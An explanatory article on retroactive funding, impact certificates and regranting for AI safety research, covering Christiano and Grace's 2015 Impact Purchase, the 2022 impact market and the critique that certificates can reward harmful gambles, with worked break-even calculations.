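# Retroactive funding, impact certificates and regranting for AI safety research

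## How paying after results differs from grants and prizes

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Foundations and individual donors fund much of it, mostly through grants. A researcher describes a project, and a funder estimates what it might be worth and pays before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Since 2014, a fairly small circle of researchers, bloggers and donors has tried other arrangements. Retroactive funding pays for work once its results are visible, and impact certificates let investors cover the costs until then. Regranting still pays in advance but lets chosen individuals decide which work to fund.

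### The terms

A prospective grant pays for work before it happens, based on a forecast of its value. With an announced prize, the funder publishes a target, and usually a sum and a deadline, before the work starts. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometers twice in two weeks.

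Retroactive funding rewards finished work for its results, without a target set beforehand. Whoever pays is called the retroactive funder. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets* (2022) calls this role the "final oracular funder".

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project, and so to any retroactive payment for it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014. A seed investor pays for the project at the start in return for a share of the certificate. In an impact market, such investors buy early and hope to sell to a retroactive funder later. They are interested in the claim on the payment, and how much credit really changes hands is debatable. Alexander points out that Harvard will not offer a professorship to whoever bought the certificate for a malaria cure, so one option is to sell only the credit for funding the work and leave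 the scientists the credit for doing it.

A regrantor is an individual who receives a budget from a donor and chooses freely which projects to support. Each resulting grant is called a regrant.

| Arrangement | Who forecasts success | Who bears the loss if the work fails | When the researcher gets money | What the funder fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective grant | The funder and its advisers | The funder | Before or during the work | The recipient, the sum and usually the project |
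| Announced prize | The contestants and their backers | The contestants and their backers | After meeting the target | The target, usually also the sum and deadline |
| Retroactive payment, no investors | The researcher | The researcher | After the work, if a funder values it | At most a budget and a general statement of interests |
| Impact certificate | Seed investors | Seed investors, up to their stake | At the start, and again later on any shares the researcher kept | At most a budget and a general statement of interests |
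| Regrant | The regrantor | The donor | Before or during the work | The regrantor and the budget |

### Judging what worked

One argument for paying after results is that funders can judge success more easily than they can predict it. Alexander, who had recently run a grants program, describes a well-meaning donor who must choose among plans to cure diseases without being an epidemiologist. The donor can ask experts, but has no easy way to consult all the epidemiologists, let alone the economists and political scientists who might also know something useful. A retroactive funder can look at the results instead. Alexander writes that penicillin obviously worked and flying cars obviously did not, and nobody needed to foresee either outcome to see it afterwards. Optimism, a blockchain project, pays software developers on the same premise, that people agree more readily about what has been useful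 than about what might become useful (*How Retro Funding Works*).

It is harder to judge in hindsight whether AI safety work succeeded than whether penicillin or flying cars did. Suppose a team proposes a tool for inspecting how a language model works internally. At the outset, a funder doesn't know whether the team will stay together, whether the tool will work, whether other researchers will use it, or whether their use of it will make any AI system safer. Three years later, anyone can look up the answers to the first three questions, but the last may still be open, and it is still hard to put a price on a safety result. The central claim is therefore right that waiting removes much of the uncertainty, and a funder who waits never pays for a team that fell apart, but how much uncertainty remains depends on the field.

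Announced prizes also pay after results and have a long record, but Clancy and colleagues explain that a funder who wants to condition payment on an outcome must be able to define that outcome and check whether it has been achieved. A grant can fund "work to improve pandemic preparedness", while a prize needs a target closer to a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. They use AI safety as an example of a problem that doesn't meet this requirement, because a policymaker can be sure that AI systems are dangerous and still be unable to define a provably safe one or check whether anybody has built it. For such problems, they rule out prizes with an absolute target. They favor research contracts, joint ventures and actively managed programs where the funder can identify capable teams, and a prize for outperforming one's peers where it cannot. The 15 mechanisms they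 compare do not include retroactive funding without a target.

Dropping the target avoids the specification problem, but researchers must then trust the funder to pay. Clancy and colleagues note that when a target is vague, the funder can declare that the researcher fell short and keep the money, and a court would struggle to overrule that decision. Researchers anticipate this and put in less effort, which economists call the hold-up problem. If a retroactive funder publishes no target at all, researchers have no promise they can enforce.

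Some schemes fall between prizes and retroactive funding. Alexander suggests that a funder might publish rough prices, such as $500,000 for an insight into AI alignment comparable to certain named earlier ones and $100,000 for a lesser one. This gives researchers a target, but it also steers them away from unusual work that doesn't resemble anything on the list.

### The cash problem and the seed investor

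Researchers need money for living expenses and computing time before they have results. A funder who pays only at the end avoids having to predict which projects will succeed, but somebody else has to finance the work. Clancy and colleagues describe the consequences for every mechanism that defers payment. Startups and university labs pay more for capital than a government does, the difference compounds with each year of waiting, and capable people without savings or backers drop out. Those who stay may work harder, since their income depends on the outcome. But if enough good teams stay out, the chance that anyone solves the problem can fall.

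Alexander argues that retroactive payment on its own amounts to giving prizes for things people have already done, and at best encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. In comments that Optimism published in 2025, a member of Wevm, a maker of programming tools that Optimism had funded, said the team could not rely on retroactive rewards alone because the rounds came too seldom and the amounts were too hard to predict.

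Seed investors are supposed to cover a project's costs until funders pay for its results. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform that has run certificate rounds since 2023, gives an invented example in *Impact certificates*. A team asks for $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics. Ivan, an investor, puts in $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys half the certificate, and others supply the rest. Three months later the model has proved useful to hospitals, and a foundation values the project at $18,000 and buys Ivan's half for $9,000. The team gets its money at the start, even though the foundation pays only after the project has worked.

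Ivan tripled his money, but the example covers only the case where the investment succeeds. At those prices, he makes a profit on average only if the chance that the model works and a foundation then buys is better than one in three. For legal reasons, Manifund's investors can use their profits only for donations to charity. They are in effect donors hoping to have more to give later, and there are far fewer such people than people who want to make money for themselves.

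Investors sometimes advance money against a reward for socially useful research. In *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025) cite Medicines Development for Global Health, which raised capital from the investment firm Adjuvant Capital for a drug against river blindness (onchocerciasis), backed by the expected sale of a priority review voucher. US law grants these vouchers to firms that win approval for certain neglected-disease drugs. A voucher speeds up the review of another drug, and firms have sold them for more than $100 million. The case shows that this kind of financing can work when a statute defines success and other companies are ready to buy the reward, but a certificate for AI safety research has neither a statutory definition of success nor ready buyers.

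### What the investor needs back

A simple calculation gives the smallest retroactive payment that would make an investment worthwhile. Suppose a project costs C and succeeds with probability p. After T years, the retroactive funder decides whether to pay, and pays with probability q if the work has succeeded. The investor wants an average yearly return of r.

Had the investor put C elsewhere at that return, it would have grown to C(1 + r)^T. The certificate brings in a payment P only if the work succeeds and the funder then pays, so its average yield is p × q × P. The investor breaks even when the two are equal, which means the payment must be at least

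P = C(1 + r)^T / (pq).

If an investor funds a $100,000 project with a one-in-five chance of success, waits three years to be paid and requires a 10% annual return, a success must pay about $666,000, assuming payment is certain. If the funder pays for only half of the successes, the required payment doubles to $1.33 million. When payment is certain, most of the markup comes from the risk of failure. Even with immediate payment, the investor would need $500,000, because one success has to cover the cost of five projects, and the three-year wait adds a third to that amount.

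The formula assumes that the investor holds the whole certificate. If the researcher keeps half, the total payment has to double again. Alexander worries about this because it means charitable money would make founders rich. An upfront grant of $50,000 toward the project would have the opposite effect, halving the payment the investor needs.

Ridley and colleagues use a more general form of the same condition. In their model, a drug company takes part only if its upfront grant, plus the discounted value of what it expects to receive after success or failure, covers the cost of testing. Without the grant, the market profits and any payment for failure, this condition reduces to the formula above with q equal to 1. They can set q to 1 because their funder publicly commits to its terms. For most of the tropical diseases they study, the best policy is a large reward for success with a smaller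 grant, so a funder can combine paying before and after results.

Breaking even on average may not be enough for an investor with a single project, who in the example loses everything four times out of five. Spreading the money across ten such projects reduces the chance of losing everything to about 11%, if their outcomes are independent. But diversification does little about q when the same foundation is expected to buy every certificate, because all ten investments fail if it changes its mind.

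### When both sides gain

Paying $666,000 for work that cost $100,000 can make sense for a foundation if it would otherwise have spent more than that to get one success. Alexander imagines an unlimited supply of malaria charities that each want $1 million. A quarter of them will produce $5 million in benefits and the rest will produce nothing. A foundation that picks winners 25% of the time must fund four charities, on average, to get one success, so it spends $4 million. An investor who picks winners 50% of the time funds two on average and spends $2 million.

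Any price between $2 million and $4 million leaves both the investor and the foundation better off. At $3 million, the investor makes $1 million on average and the foundation saves $1 million compared with making grants itself. Below $2 million the investor loses money, and above $4 million the foundation would do better making grants.

The whole gain comes from the investor's better judgment. If the investor also picked winners 25% of the time, the range would shrink to a single price of $4 million, and any charge for waiting would wipe it out. Where everyone can already see that a project is good, certificates are worse than useless to the foundation. Alexander describes a $1 million project that all agree will yield $5 million: the first buyers take the shares at cost and resell them for nearly the full value, and the funder ends up paying close to $5 million for something a $1 million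 grant would have bought. (The investor's losses also stop at the stake, however much damage a project does, which can make harmful gambles attractive.)

Alexander's example leaves out the investor's wait and the risk of not being paid, both of which the break-even formula includes. With a three-year wait at 10% a year, the investor's minimum price rises from $2 million to about $2.66 million. If the investor expects payment for only half of the successes, it rises to $5.32 million, which is above the foundation's $4 million ceiling. A deal is possible only if the chance of payment is at least two in three. A foundation whose own money earns 10% a year while it waits can afford to pay more, but even then the chance must be better than one in two. An investor twice as good as the foundation at picking projects therefore gains nothing if the foundation is as likely as not to refuse payment.

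Alexander gives several reasons for such doubts among investors. A new chief executive might fund a third fewer projects, or the foundation might leave the field altogether, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A fixed pot creates a different risk, because investors who buy $10 million of certificates in pursuit of $1 million in payments recover on average a tenth of their money. He would prefer many funders with open-ended commitments, so that the departure of one hardly matters, but he concedes that this describes a mature market and not a way to start one. Commenting on *What happened to impact markets?*, an essay that Manifund published in 2026, one reader still objected that there is little incentive to do good work if nobody can be sure that a funder will reward it.

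### Regranting pays before results

Regranting funds projects before their results are known. A regrantor chooses a project to fund with a donor's money, and the donor bears the loss if nothing comes of it. Like the other schemes, regranting responds to the complaint that a central funder lacks the knowledge to choose. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, said it launched its regranting program in 2022 because large funders are not always aware of the best opportunities. It looked for people with specialist expertise and their own networks. Manifund made much the same case in 2026, arguing that contacts, location and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

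Regranting involves little procedure. As Manifund described it in 2023, a donor divides money among regrantors, each regrantor chooses projects and publicly explains each grant, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission before releasing the funds. Manifund can veto a grant but defers strongly to the regrantor's judgment.

In Alexander's example, a regrantor who chose projects as well as the investor would deliver one success for every $2 million of the donor's money, with no investor's profit to cover and no uncertainty about who pays at the end. On those numbers, regranting easily beats certificates, but the donor has to find this person in advance. A buyer of certificates does not need to know who has good judgment, because investors who choose badly lose their own money. When a regrantor chooses badly, the donor bears the loss, and the main sanction for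 the regrantor is a smaller budget next time.

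## Christiano's certificates of impact and the 2015 Impact Purchase

*Certificates of impact*, which Paul Christiano posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2014, introduced donors to the idea of selling the credit for a good deed. Effective altruists normally each try to do as much good as possible, and Christiano (2014) proposed that they instead collect certificates for as much good as possible.

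### How the certificates work

Anyone who does something good may declare a certificate for it, and a line at the end of a blog post is enough. Users of the system treat owning the certificate as the same as having done the deed. The owner can sell the certificate, barter it or divide it into shares. A buyer should honor a certificate only if it comes from whoever did the work and no other certificate covers the same work. Each buyer decides separately what the deed was worth.

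Everybody starts out holding the certificates for their own deeds, so nothing changes if nobody trades. A foundation that pays in advance and receives the certificate has made an ordinary grant, and one that buys it afterwards has awarded something like a prize. Resale also lets seed investors take part. In Christiano's example, investors finance a malaria vaccine and later sell the certificate to a philanthropist. Knowing how the vaccine turned out, the philanthropist pays what they would have paid to bring it about.

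### The lowest price a seller should accept

Selling a certificate doesn't undo the work it represents, so any offer above zero looks like free money to the seller. To address this when they began buying certificates, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace asked sellers in their announcement to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the good their project had done in exchange for the money (Christiano and Grace, 2015).

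This rule sets a minimum price. Let V be the size of a donation to the best cause the seller knows that would do as much good as the deed. A seller who sells the whole certificate for a price P gives up V worth of good and gets P to do good with, so the sale makes sense only if P ≥ V. For a fraction f of the certificate, the minimum is fV. The time and money already spent on the work no longer matter. If an essay written in a weekend did as much good as a $1,000 donation, half of its certificate should sell for at least $500. If an essay took a year and helped nobody, the minimum price of its certificate is zero.

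One commenter wanted to sell the certificate for a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. If the donation was $1,000, V is easy to find because the seller could make the same donation again. Christiano and Grace answered that they would find an asking price far below $1,000 hard to believe, but that one slightly below it was reasonable because a repeat donation brings another tax deduction.

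The rule is a convention, not a literal description of what a sale does. In *Losing a certificate* (2015), Christiano and Grace conceded that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, should in some sense always take the money. But if the offer is too low, the seller should perhaps return the money immediately, because the buyer may have a better use for it.

### Why price should match cost

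The convention is meant to make prices informative. Suppose everyone who values cosmology research (Christiano's example) uses certificates, and the certificate for a certain kind of result trades at $1,000. A laboratory that can produce such a result for $800 gains $200 by selling the certificate. A laboratory that would have to spend $1,200 should buy someone else's certificate instead, because owning it counts as having done the work. Laboratories therefore adjust their output until the last result costs about as much to produce as its certificate sells for. Donors keep buying as long as they would have paid that much to bring the result about, so the price also matches what the last willing donor would pay. If sellers accepted any offer, finished work could sell for almost nothing, and the price would not show whether more of it was worth the cost.

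However, work that cost only $100 also sells for $1,000, and donors pay the difference to people who happened to have cheap opportunities. Christiano saw that this would affect early users most. He imagined high-energy physicists who can hardly avoid doing some cosmology and are paid for results they would have produced anyway. He guessed that so many cheap opportunities go unused that taking them matters more than these transfers.

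A certificate's price also depends only on the buyer who values it most. If a result costs $1,000 and two donors each value it at $600, neither buys, although it is worth $1,200 to them together. Splitting the certificate doesn't help, because half of it costs $500 and is worth only $300 to each. In the comments on Christiano and Grace's *Impact Purchase: Round 2* (2015), one of the organizers acknowledged that certificates go wrong in this case and that a correct system would have to combine them with some other idea. The same problem would affect AI safety research whenever several funders want the same work done.

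### Dividing the credit

Altruists often measure what they have achieved by asking what would have happened without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this counterfactual impact as

CounterfactualImpact(Agent) = Value(World) − Value(World/Agent),

where the last term is the value of the world without the agent. Take a project worth $100 that needs both a programmer and a donor. Without either of them it is worth nothing, so each has an impact of $100 − $0 = $100, and together they claim $200. A funder who paid on this basis would pay twice what the project was worth.

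Counterfactual reasoning can also draw people into the wrong project. If the programmer and the donor could each do something else worth $60, both will still join the $100 project because $100 is more than $60. They then produce $100 instead of the $120 they could have produced separately.

Certificates prevent this because each project has only one, and its shares must add up to the whole. If the programmer takes $70, the donor gets $30. If each has an alternative worth $60, no split satisfies both, and they are right to pursue their alternatives instead. If the donor's alternative is worth only $30, any split that gives the programmer between $60 and $70 makes the project worthwhile for both.

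The certificate doesn't determine which split is right. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds across every possible order of joining. Here whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds $100, so each gets $50. A programmer with a $60 alternative would decline that split. Christiano and Grace left the split to negotiation, as business partners do with profits.

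A commenter on their announcement raised the case of Harvard's student effective altruism group, which several people had probably each saved from collapse at some point. Under the seller's rule, each of them would ask for the value of everything the group went on to do. Christiano and Grace replied at first that they did not expect to buy collaborative work. By the second round they had a policy for it, explained in *Impact purchase: changes and round 2* (2015). A group could sell its project if the members agreed unanimously on what to do with the proceeds. Individuals could sell their own contributions, but at a discount, because the organizers could not tell how much of the credit belonged to each. For a cake worth $10, they might pay $2 to whoever provided the ingredients or $3 to whoever baked it.

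Explicit shares may also discourage people. In *Implicit causal accounting vs. Explicit causal accounting* (2015), Christiano and Grace noted that people who become less optimistic about their own impact might do less good.

### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and Grace set aside $10,000 for 2015, to spend in ten rounds of $1,000. They bought only finished work, and up to about half of any certificate. They paid for the results so far, so a donated lottery ticket that had already lost would be worth nothing. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), they acknowledged that paying only for finished work left projects without starting capital, and suggested that small projects could grow gradually or find philanthropists to finance them.

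Each applicant named an asking price. According to Ben Kuhn, one of the first sellers, this price affected whether a sale took place but not how much the seller received. Applicants therefore had no reason to ask for more than the lowest price they would accept.

| Round | Project | Share bought by the organizers | Price paid | Implied price of the whole | Organizers' estimate of donations stimulated |
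|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben Kuhn's review of research on donation matching | 50% | $600 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 1 | Oliver Habryka's organization of fan parties | 3% | $400 | About $13,300 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean's founding of EA Melbourne | 1/70 | $1,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | The same | 1/70 | $1,700 | $119,000 | $70,000 |

The organizers compared projects by the donations to effective altruist causes that each would stimulate. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) shows how rough these estimates were. The organizers guessed that a full understanding of donation matching would add $6,000 a year to such donations. They credited Kuhn's review with a thirtieth of that understanding and a useful life of three years, which comes to $600. Habryka had coordinated parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online fan fiction.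 They multiplied the 1,300 guests by $15 and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit. They set aside three of the eight submissions as too hard to evaluate, mainly because they could not separate the applicant's contribution from other people's.

EA Melbourne, a local effective altruism group, was one of 12 submissions in the second round. The organizers valued the city's whole effective altruist community at about $100,000 a year over at least five years, and gave the formal group 10% of the credit. They based this share on a few conversations and what they called "a vague intuitive feeling". A 20% share would have roughly doubled the estimate.

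Two outside buyers joined in the third round. One of them, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid $200 for 0.4% of EA Melbourne, a price that valued the whole project at $50,000. Christiano and Grace bought at a valuation of $119,000 in the same round. Cotton-Barratt also bought a third of Kuhn's review from them at the same rate they had paid.

None of the projects in the table was AI safety research. The closest submission was a chapter of a doctoral thesis on the complexity of human values, a subject that matters to people trying to give AI systems acceptable goals. The organizers were so unsure of its content that they did not expect to outbid its author. Another participant rated it more highly but did not buy any of it. That participant had estimated how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, would need to write something similar and what its researchers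 cost.

By December the organizers had spent half their budget. In *Final Round of the Impact Purchase*, Christiano (2015) announced that they would spend the other $5,000 that month under simpler rules. Sellers would send one sentence and a price, and haggling was allowed. The organizers had stopped trying to reward honest asking prices, because doing so made the process much more burdensome for everyone and never worked well with several buyers. A seller who accepts a low price in public, for instance, may get lower offers in later rounds. Few new people applied each month unless the organizers tried to attract them.

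The organizers also found it hard to evaluate projects meaningfully but quickly enough to justify the effort at these sums. At $50 an hour, 20 hours of evaluation would cost as much as everything they bought in a normal round. They expected to get faster with practice and with more projects to compare.

### What a buyer gets

According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* entry, the new holder can claim credit for the project's impact, and the people who did the work must acknowledge that they have sold it. Other people may not go along with this. Kuhn expected that people might still give him close to 100% of the social status for a post he had half sold. But he thought Christiano and Grace were mainly buying an incentive for him to do more work that they would value, and that their claim to half the post only stopped him from selling the same half again. This is a good answer to the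 objection about reputation, since it works even if nobody changes their opinion of the author.

However, the prospect of payment has to change what people do, and in 2015 it mostly could not. Carey and McLean founded their group in 2013, before Christiano published the idea. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that the awards were far smaller than the cost of starting a project, so they would tend to reward things people were going to do anyway. Christiano and Grace agreed that this would mostly be true, but in *The effect of purchasing a certificate* (2015) they argued that even a small, imperfect system could grow into a significant source of funding and incentives. The payments did have some direct effects. Carey said the money would help him study machine learning, and McLean reinvested his in San Francisco's effective altruism community. But a funder who wants such effects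 can give grants to promising people without putting a value on their past work.

In the comments on the final round, someone asked why the organizers paid full price, arguing that if the scheme makes a project only 10% more likely, a buyer should pay 10% of its value. The reply disputed only the word "should". The seller's rule suggests a fuller answer, because a seller who treats the sale as undoing the deed will refuse a tenth of the project's value. The objection still holds for a single buyer, since paying $100 for a $100 project that became 10% more likely brings about only $10 of additional good. That percentage can rise only if researchers come to expect such payments, which requires many buyers or one with a long record of purchases.

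Confidence matters for resale too. In a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's proposal, a critic compared certificates to money, which people hold because they expect others to accept it. If many certificates turned out to be false, the critic argued, holders would rush to sell, and charity trustees with a legal duty to protect their assets would have to join them. The reply was that a philanthropist stuck with an unsaleable certificate is like one who has made a grant, since the money is gone but the good is done. That should satisfy a foundation that meant to keep the certificate, but not a seed investor who bought it to resell. Christiano and Grace doubted that mainstream investors would ever take an interest, because a philanthropist could directly buy any certificate simple enough for such an investor.

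Carey, who had sold part of EA Melbourne, later proposed that a certificate should carry only the credit for being a project's patron. *Will "impact certificates" value only impact?* compares an artist living off a $10 million trust fund with a broke one who can't paint without a buyer. Carey argues that most people would pay more for the second artist's certificate because that artist's patron makes the painting possible. He adds that if a researcher sold all the impact of some work and then won a prize for it, few people would expect the prize to go to the certificate's owner. If patronage accounts for a fifth of a project's impact, buyers could make the project happen for a fifth of the price, which might attract more buyers.

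The price of this kind of certificate would be a poorer measure of a project's worth, since it would reflect only the funder's contribution. These certificates would also be poorly suited to resale. Carey expects people to give the most credit to a patron who pays before the work, less to one who pays afterwards, and less still to someone who compensates an earlier patron. A seed investor needs the price to rise, so news of the project's success would have to add more value than each resale takes away.

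One commenter defended full transfer on narrower grounds, arguing that selling the whole certificate means giving up any right to a later reward, and that a worker who wants to keep some credit can keep a share. Investors in Manifund's certificate rounds from 2023 onward bought much the same right to later rewards.

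## The 2022 impact market and the objection that it rewards harmful gambles

In May 2022, Denis (now Dawn) Drescher, Matt Brooks and Dony Christie opened a website where people could issue and sell impact certificates. They wanted nonprofits to work more like companies, with funders paying for outcomes. They had spent much of the previous year thinking about what could go wrong, but in June two critics argued that such a market would reward people for taking risks with everyone else's safety.

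### The Forum contest

The team first tried out the site with a contest for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. They announced that they and other funders wanted to spend about $10,000 on posts from May and June. The team was also receiving an investment recommended through the FTX Future Fund's regranting program. They warned authors not to take money from investors in advance, because that might break securities law. The contest therefore had certificates and a retroactive funder but no seed investors.

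Drescher's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reported 20 valid submissions. The team had expected about 40% of them to be new, but only three (15%) were. The team valued the posts by estimating how much money and time it would take to commission something as good. They then offered to buy 20% of each selected post's certificate. These offers used up roughly the whole budget and implied that the selected posts were worth about $50,000 in total. The posts covered varied subjects, including training health workers to prevent newborn deaths and the slow spread of good conversations about advanced AI among machine learning researchers. Most authors accepted the offers, and one negotiated a higher price.

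Like Christiano and Grace in 2015, the team had mostly bought work that already existed. Drescher concluded that seed investment was crucial. Authors who sell shares cheaply before starting show that they needed the money, so a retroactive funder can be more confident that the payment made a difference.

### Why investors can ignore harm

The critics were Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had bought certificate shares in the Impact Purchase, and a Forum user who posts as Ofer. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) start from the fact that a certificate can't be worth less than zero. If a project does terrible damage, its certificate is worth zero, the same as if the project had achieved nothing, so investors have no financial reason to care about the difference. Drescher calls this gap between an investor's returns and a project's effects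 "distribution mismatch". The critics thought Ryan Carey, the cofounder of EA Melbourne, was probably the first to point it out.

Let V be the net value of a project's outcome, which is negative if the project does harm. A well-informed retroactive funder pays V when it is positive and nothing otherwise, so the average payment is E[max(V, 0)]. The project's average value to the world is E[V]. The difference is the average harm, E[max(−V, 0)], which investors ignore.

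Alexander's *Impact Markets* gives the example of a project that costs $1 million and cures malaria in Senegal, a benefit of $5 million. There is also a 25% chance that the cure gives everyone cancer, which does $100 million of harm.

| Outcome | Chance | Value to the world | Payment to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure without side effects | 75% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cure that causes cancer | 25% | −$95 million | $0 |
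| Average | | −$20 million | $3.75 million |

No sensible charity would fund this project, but an investor who cares only about money would make $2.75 million on average. The size of the harm doesn't affect that profit. If the cancer did $100 billion of damage, the investor would still expect to receive $3.75 million before costs. The investor would break even if the chance of cancer were 80%.

A careful funder could refuse to buy such a certificate even when the cure worked. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt reply that a certificate's price depends on whoever will pay the most for it later. If nine funders refuse and a tenth will buy, the nine hardly affect the price. Grants have a similar weakness, since one donor can fund a project that everyone else considers dangerous, but that donor has to think the project is a good idea. In an impact market, nobody has to think so at the start, as long as investors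 expect that someone may like the result. In the comments, Ofer imagined that everyone in effective altruism had considered the founding of OpenAI harmful on balance. If investors had seen a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for OpenAI's certificates, the certificates would still have been worth about $100 million.

Hindsight makes matters worse because people tend to underestimate how risky a gamble was once it has paid off. Even a funder who tries to judge the original risk may therefore be too generous. The contest's organizers described a related problem in a passage they cut from the announcement and later posted in the comments. Someone could try many dangerous projects and issue certificates only for those that happened to go well, so a buyer would see a few successes and none of the failures.

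Ofer and Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to people who set up impact markets. If a market does a lot of good, its founders might sell certificates for having created it, but if it does a lot of harm, they don't have to pay for the damage. The critics wanted funders to pay people for setting up impact markets only in advance, and to promise never to do so retroactively. They also thought nobody should launch one without at least weak agreement among effective altruists.

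The team's own plans raised this issue, because it accepted contest entries about impact markets and reserved the right to resell what it bought. When Ofer asked where the proceeds would go, Drescher said they would go to the public benefit corporation that the team was forming. She was reluctant to promise never to resell, partly because it would look odd if the team wouldn't use its own system. Christie was more willing to compromise and said the team should probably not sell the impact of its work on impact markets for years or decades, if ever.

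### Safety research that speeds up AI

The harm from AI safety research can be much harder to see than the harm in Alexander's example, where everyone can see that the cure causes cancer. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers need $100,000 to develop a better way of training language models with human feedback. There is a 60% chance that it makes the models safer, which a funder would value at $500,000. There is a 40% chance that it mainly helps companies build more capable models sooner, which does $1 million of harm. The project's expected value is then −$100,000, even before subtracting its cost.

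If the funder recognizes the harm and refuses to pay, the investor receives $300,000 on average, three times the stake. But the funder may not be able to tell the two outcomes apart. A funder who pays whenever the method works would pay $500,000 in both cases. The investor then profits from the harmful outcome too, so the incentive is even worse than in the malaria example.

This uncertainty arose on the team's later platform. According to *The top AI safety bets for 2023*, one evaluator feared that a paper on using natural language feedback to improve code generation had done harm by advancing AI capabilities, and there is no simple way to check whether it did.

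Ofer was also concerned about Forum posts. Someone with an idea that could greatly speed up the development of artificial general intelligence usually can't make money by posting it, but an impact market could change that. One commenter replied that the risk already existed and that moderators could remove such posts. Ofer answered that if such a post did turn out to be transformative, almost all alignment researchers would see at least a 10% chance of an extremely harmful effect, but investors would treat that effect as neutral. This changed the commenter's mind.

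How much this matters depends on how many safety projects could do serious harm. Ofer believes that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this view unusual, because she could think of few ways most Forum posts might do damage. Ofer's claim seems too strong for a podcast or a literature review, but it is plausible for new training methods, since companies can use the same method to make a model safer or more useful.

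### Paying no more than a project was worth at the start

The team's main safeguard was a rule for buyers called Attributed Impact. A buyer values a project at the lower of its expected value before it began and its apparent value now. The malaria project had an expected value of −$20 million before it began, so nobody following the rule would pay for it, however well it turned out. Investors who expect every buyer to follow the rule have no reason to fund the project.

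Taken literally, the rule would also block good projects. Each malaria charity in Alexander's other example has a one-in-four chance of producing $5 million in value, so it is worth $1.25 million in advance, and a buyer could pay no more than that for a success. An investor with those odds needs $4 million to break even. It would be better to use ex ante value only as a test, refusing to buy anything that looked harmful at the start and paying for everything else by its results. The announcement's short version of the rule, under which posts should be "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky", is closer to this.

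Either version fails if some buyers ignore it, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected many funders to prefer the simpler rule of buying whatever impact they like. Ofer complained that the announcement encouraged this by promising payment for outcomes in its opening and mentioning Attributed Impact only under less important details. Drescher replied that few people would read complicated rules for a chance at a few hundred dollars. That is probably true, but it supports the critics' point that the simple rule is likely to spread.

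The critics also worried that someone might start with a safe project, issue a certificate, and later add something dangerous. The team answered that the certificate would not cover the addition. Ofer thought this answer worked only for specific certificates, not for one that covered founding an organization without listing its activities.

Alexander points out another drawback, that funders still have to predict risks. He adds that it is probably easier to see whether a project could have had bad effects than to predict whether it will succeed. That seems right for a drug trial, but less so for AI research.

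### Making investors pay for harm

Other proposals would put investors' own money at risk. A commenter called Harsimony suggested that participants deposit collateral, which the retroactive funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. In the malaria example, the investor expects a profit of $2.75 million and has a 25% chance of losing the deposit. The deposit would therefore have to exceed $11 million, or 11 times the cost of the project, to make the gamble unprofitable. Few people who want to start a charity could raise that much, and a large deposit would discourage good projects that carry some risk.

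Someone also has to set the deposit before the work begins, which requires the centralized forecasting that certificates were meant to avoid. One commenter predicted that traders would move to a rival exchange that required no collateral. Another replied that charities and final buyers would not follow them, and the first conceded the point, though this is reassuring only if the final buyers care about the safeguards.

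Compulsory insurance, an idea Drescher loved, would make investors account for harm and leave insurers rather than the funder to forecast it. Everyone who issues a certificate would have to buy a policy covering the full cost of any harm, and a trusted board would assess the damage afterwards. For the malaria project, an insurer would need a premium of at least $25 million (25% of $100 million). No investor would pay that to receive a few million, so the project would not go ahead.

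But the policy has to be in place before the project starts. One commenter imagined Bob, whose project has a 50% chance of saving one person and a 50% chance of killing two. If Bob can wait to buy insurance until he has saved someone, the policy costs almost nothing. Few people in 2022 expected to sell their impact, so few would have bought insurance in advance. Nor could any insurer pay for an existential catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to make a claim. Insurance would therefore work best for moderate, measurable harms, which were not the critics' main worry.

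Short selling doesn't help in the same way. A short seller borrows a certificate, sells it and hopes to buy it back later for less. Ofer imagines a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million. Otherwise they will be worth nothing, so today's fair price is $100,000. Someone who sold the certificates short at $60,000 because they thought the project was a terrible idea would lose $40,000 on average. The $100,000 price correctly forecasts what buyers will pay, but it doesn't account for the harm.

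Short sellers could still make money by publishing evidence that persuaded funders not to buy. Their profit would depend on funders who care about ex ante harm. Drescher wanted to encourage this kind of short selling and offered prizes for exposing bad certificates. Ofer also doubted that people in effective altruism would criticize each other's work openly, and noted that warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to it.

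### Removing dangerous certificates

The team could also refuse to list a project. Their market ran on an ordinary web server, so they could hide or delete certificates or shut down the site. They limited the first round to Forum posts and offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee that would review submissions. In the contest, Drescher spent extra time on one post before deciding that it was probably beneficial, and excluded another that seemed slightly harmful.

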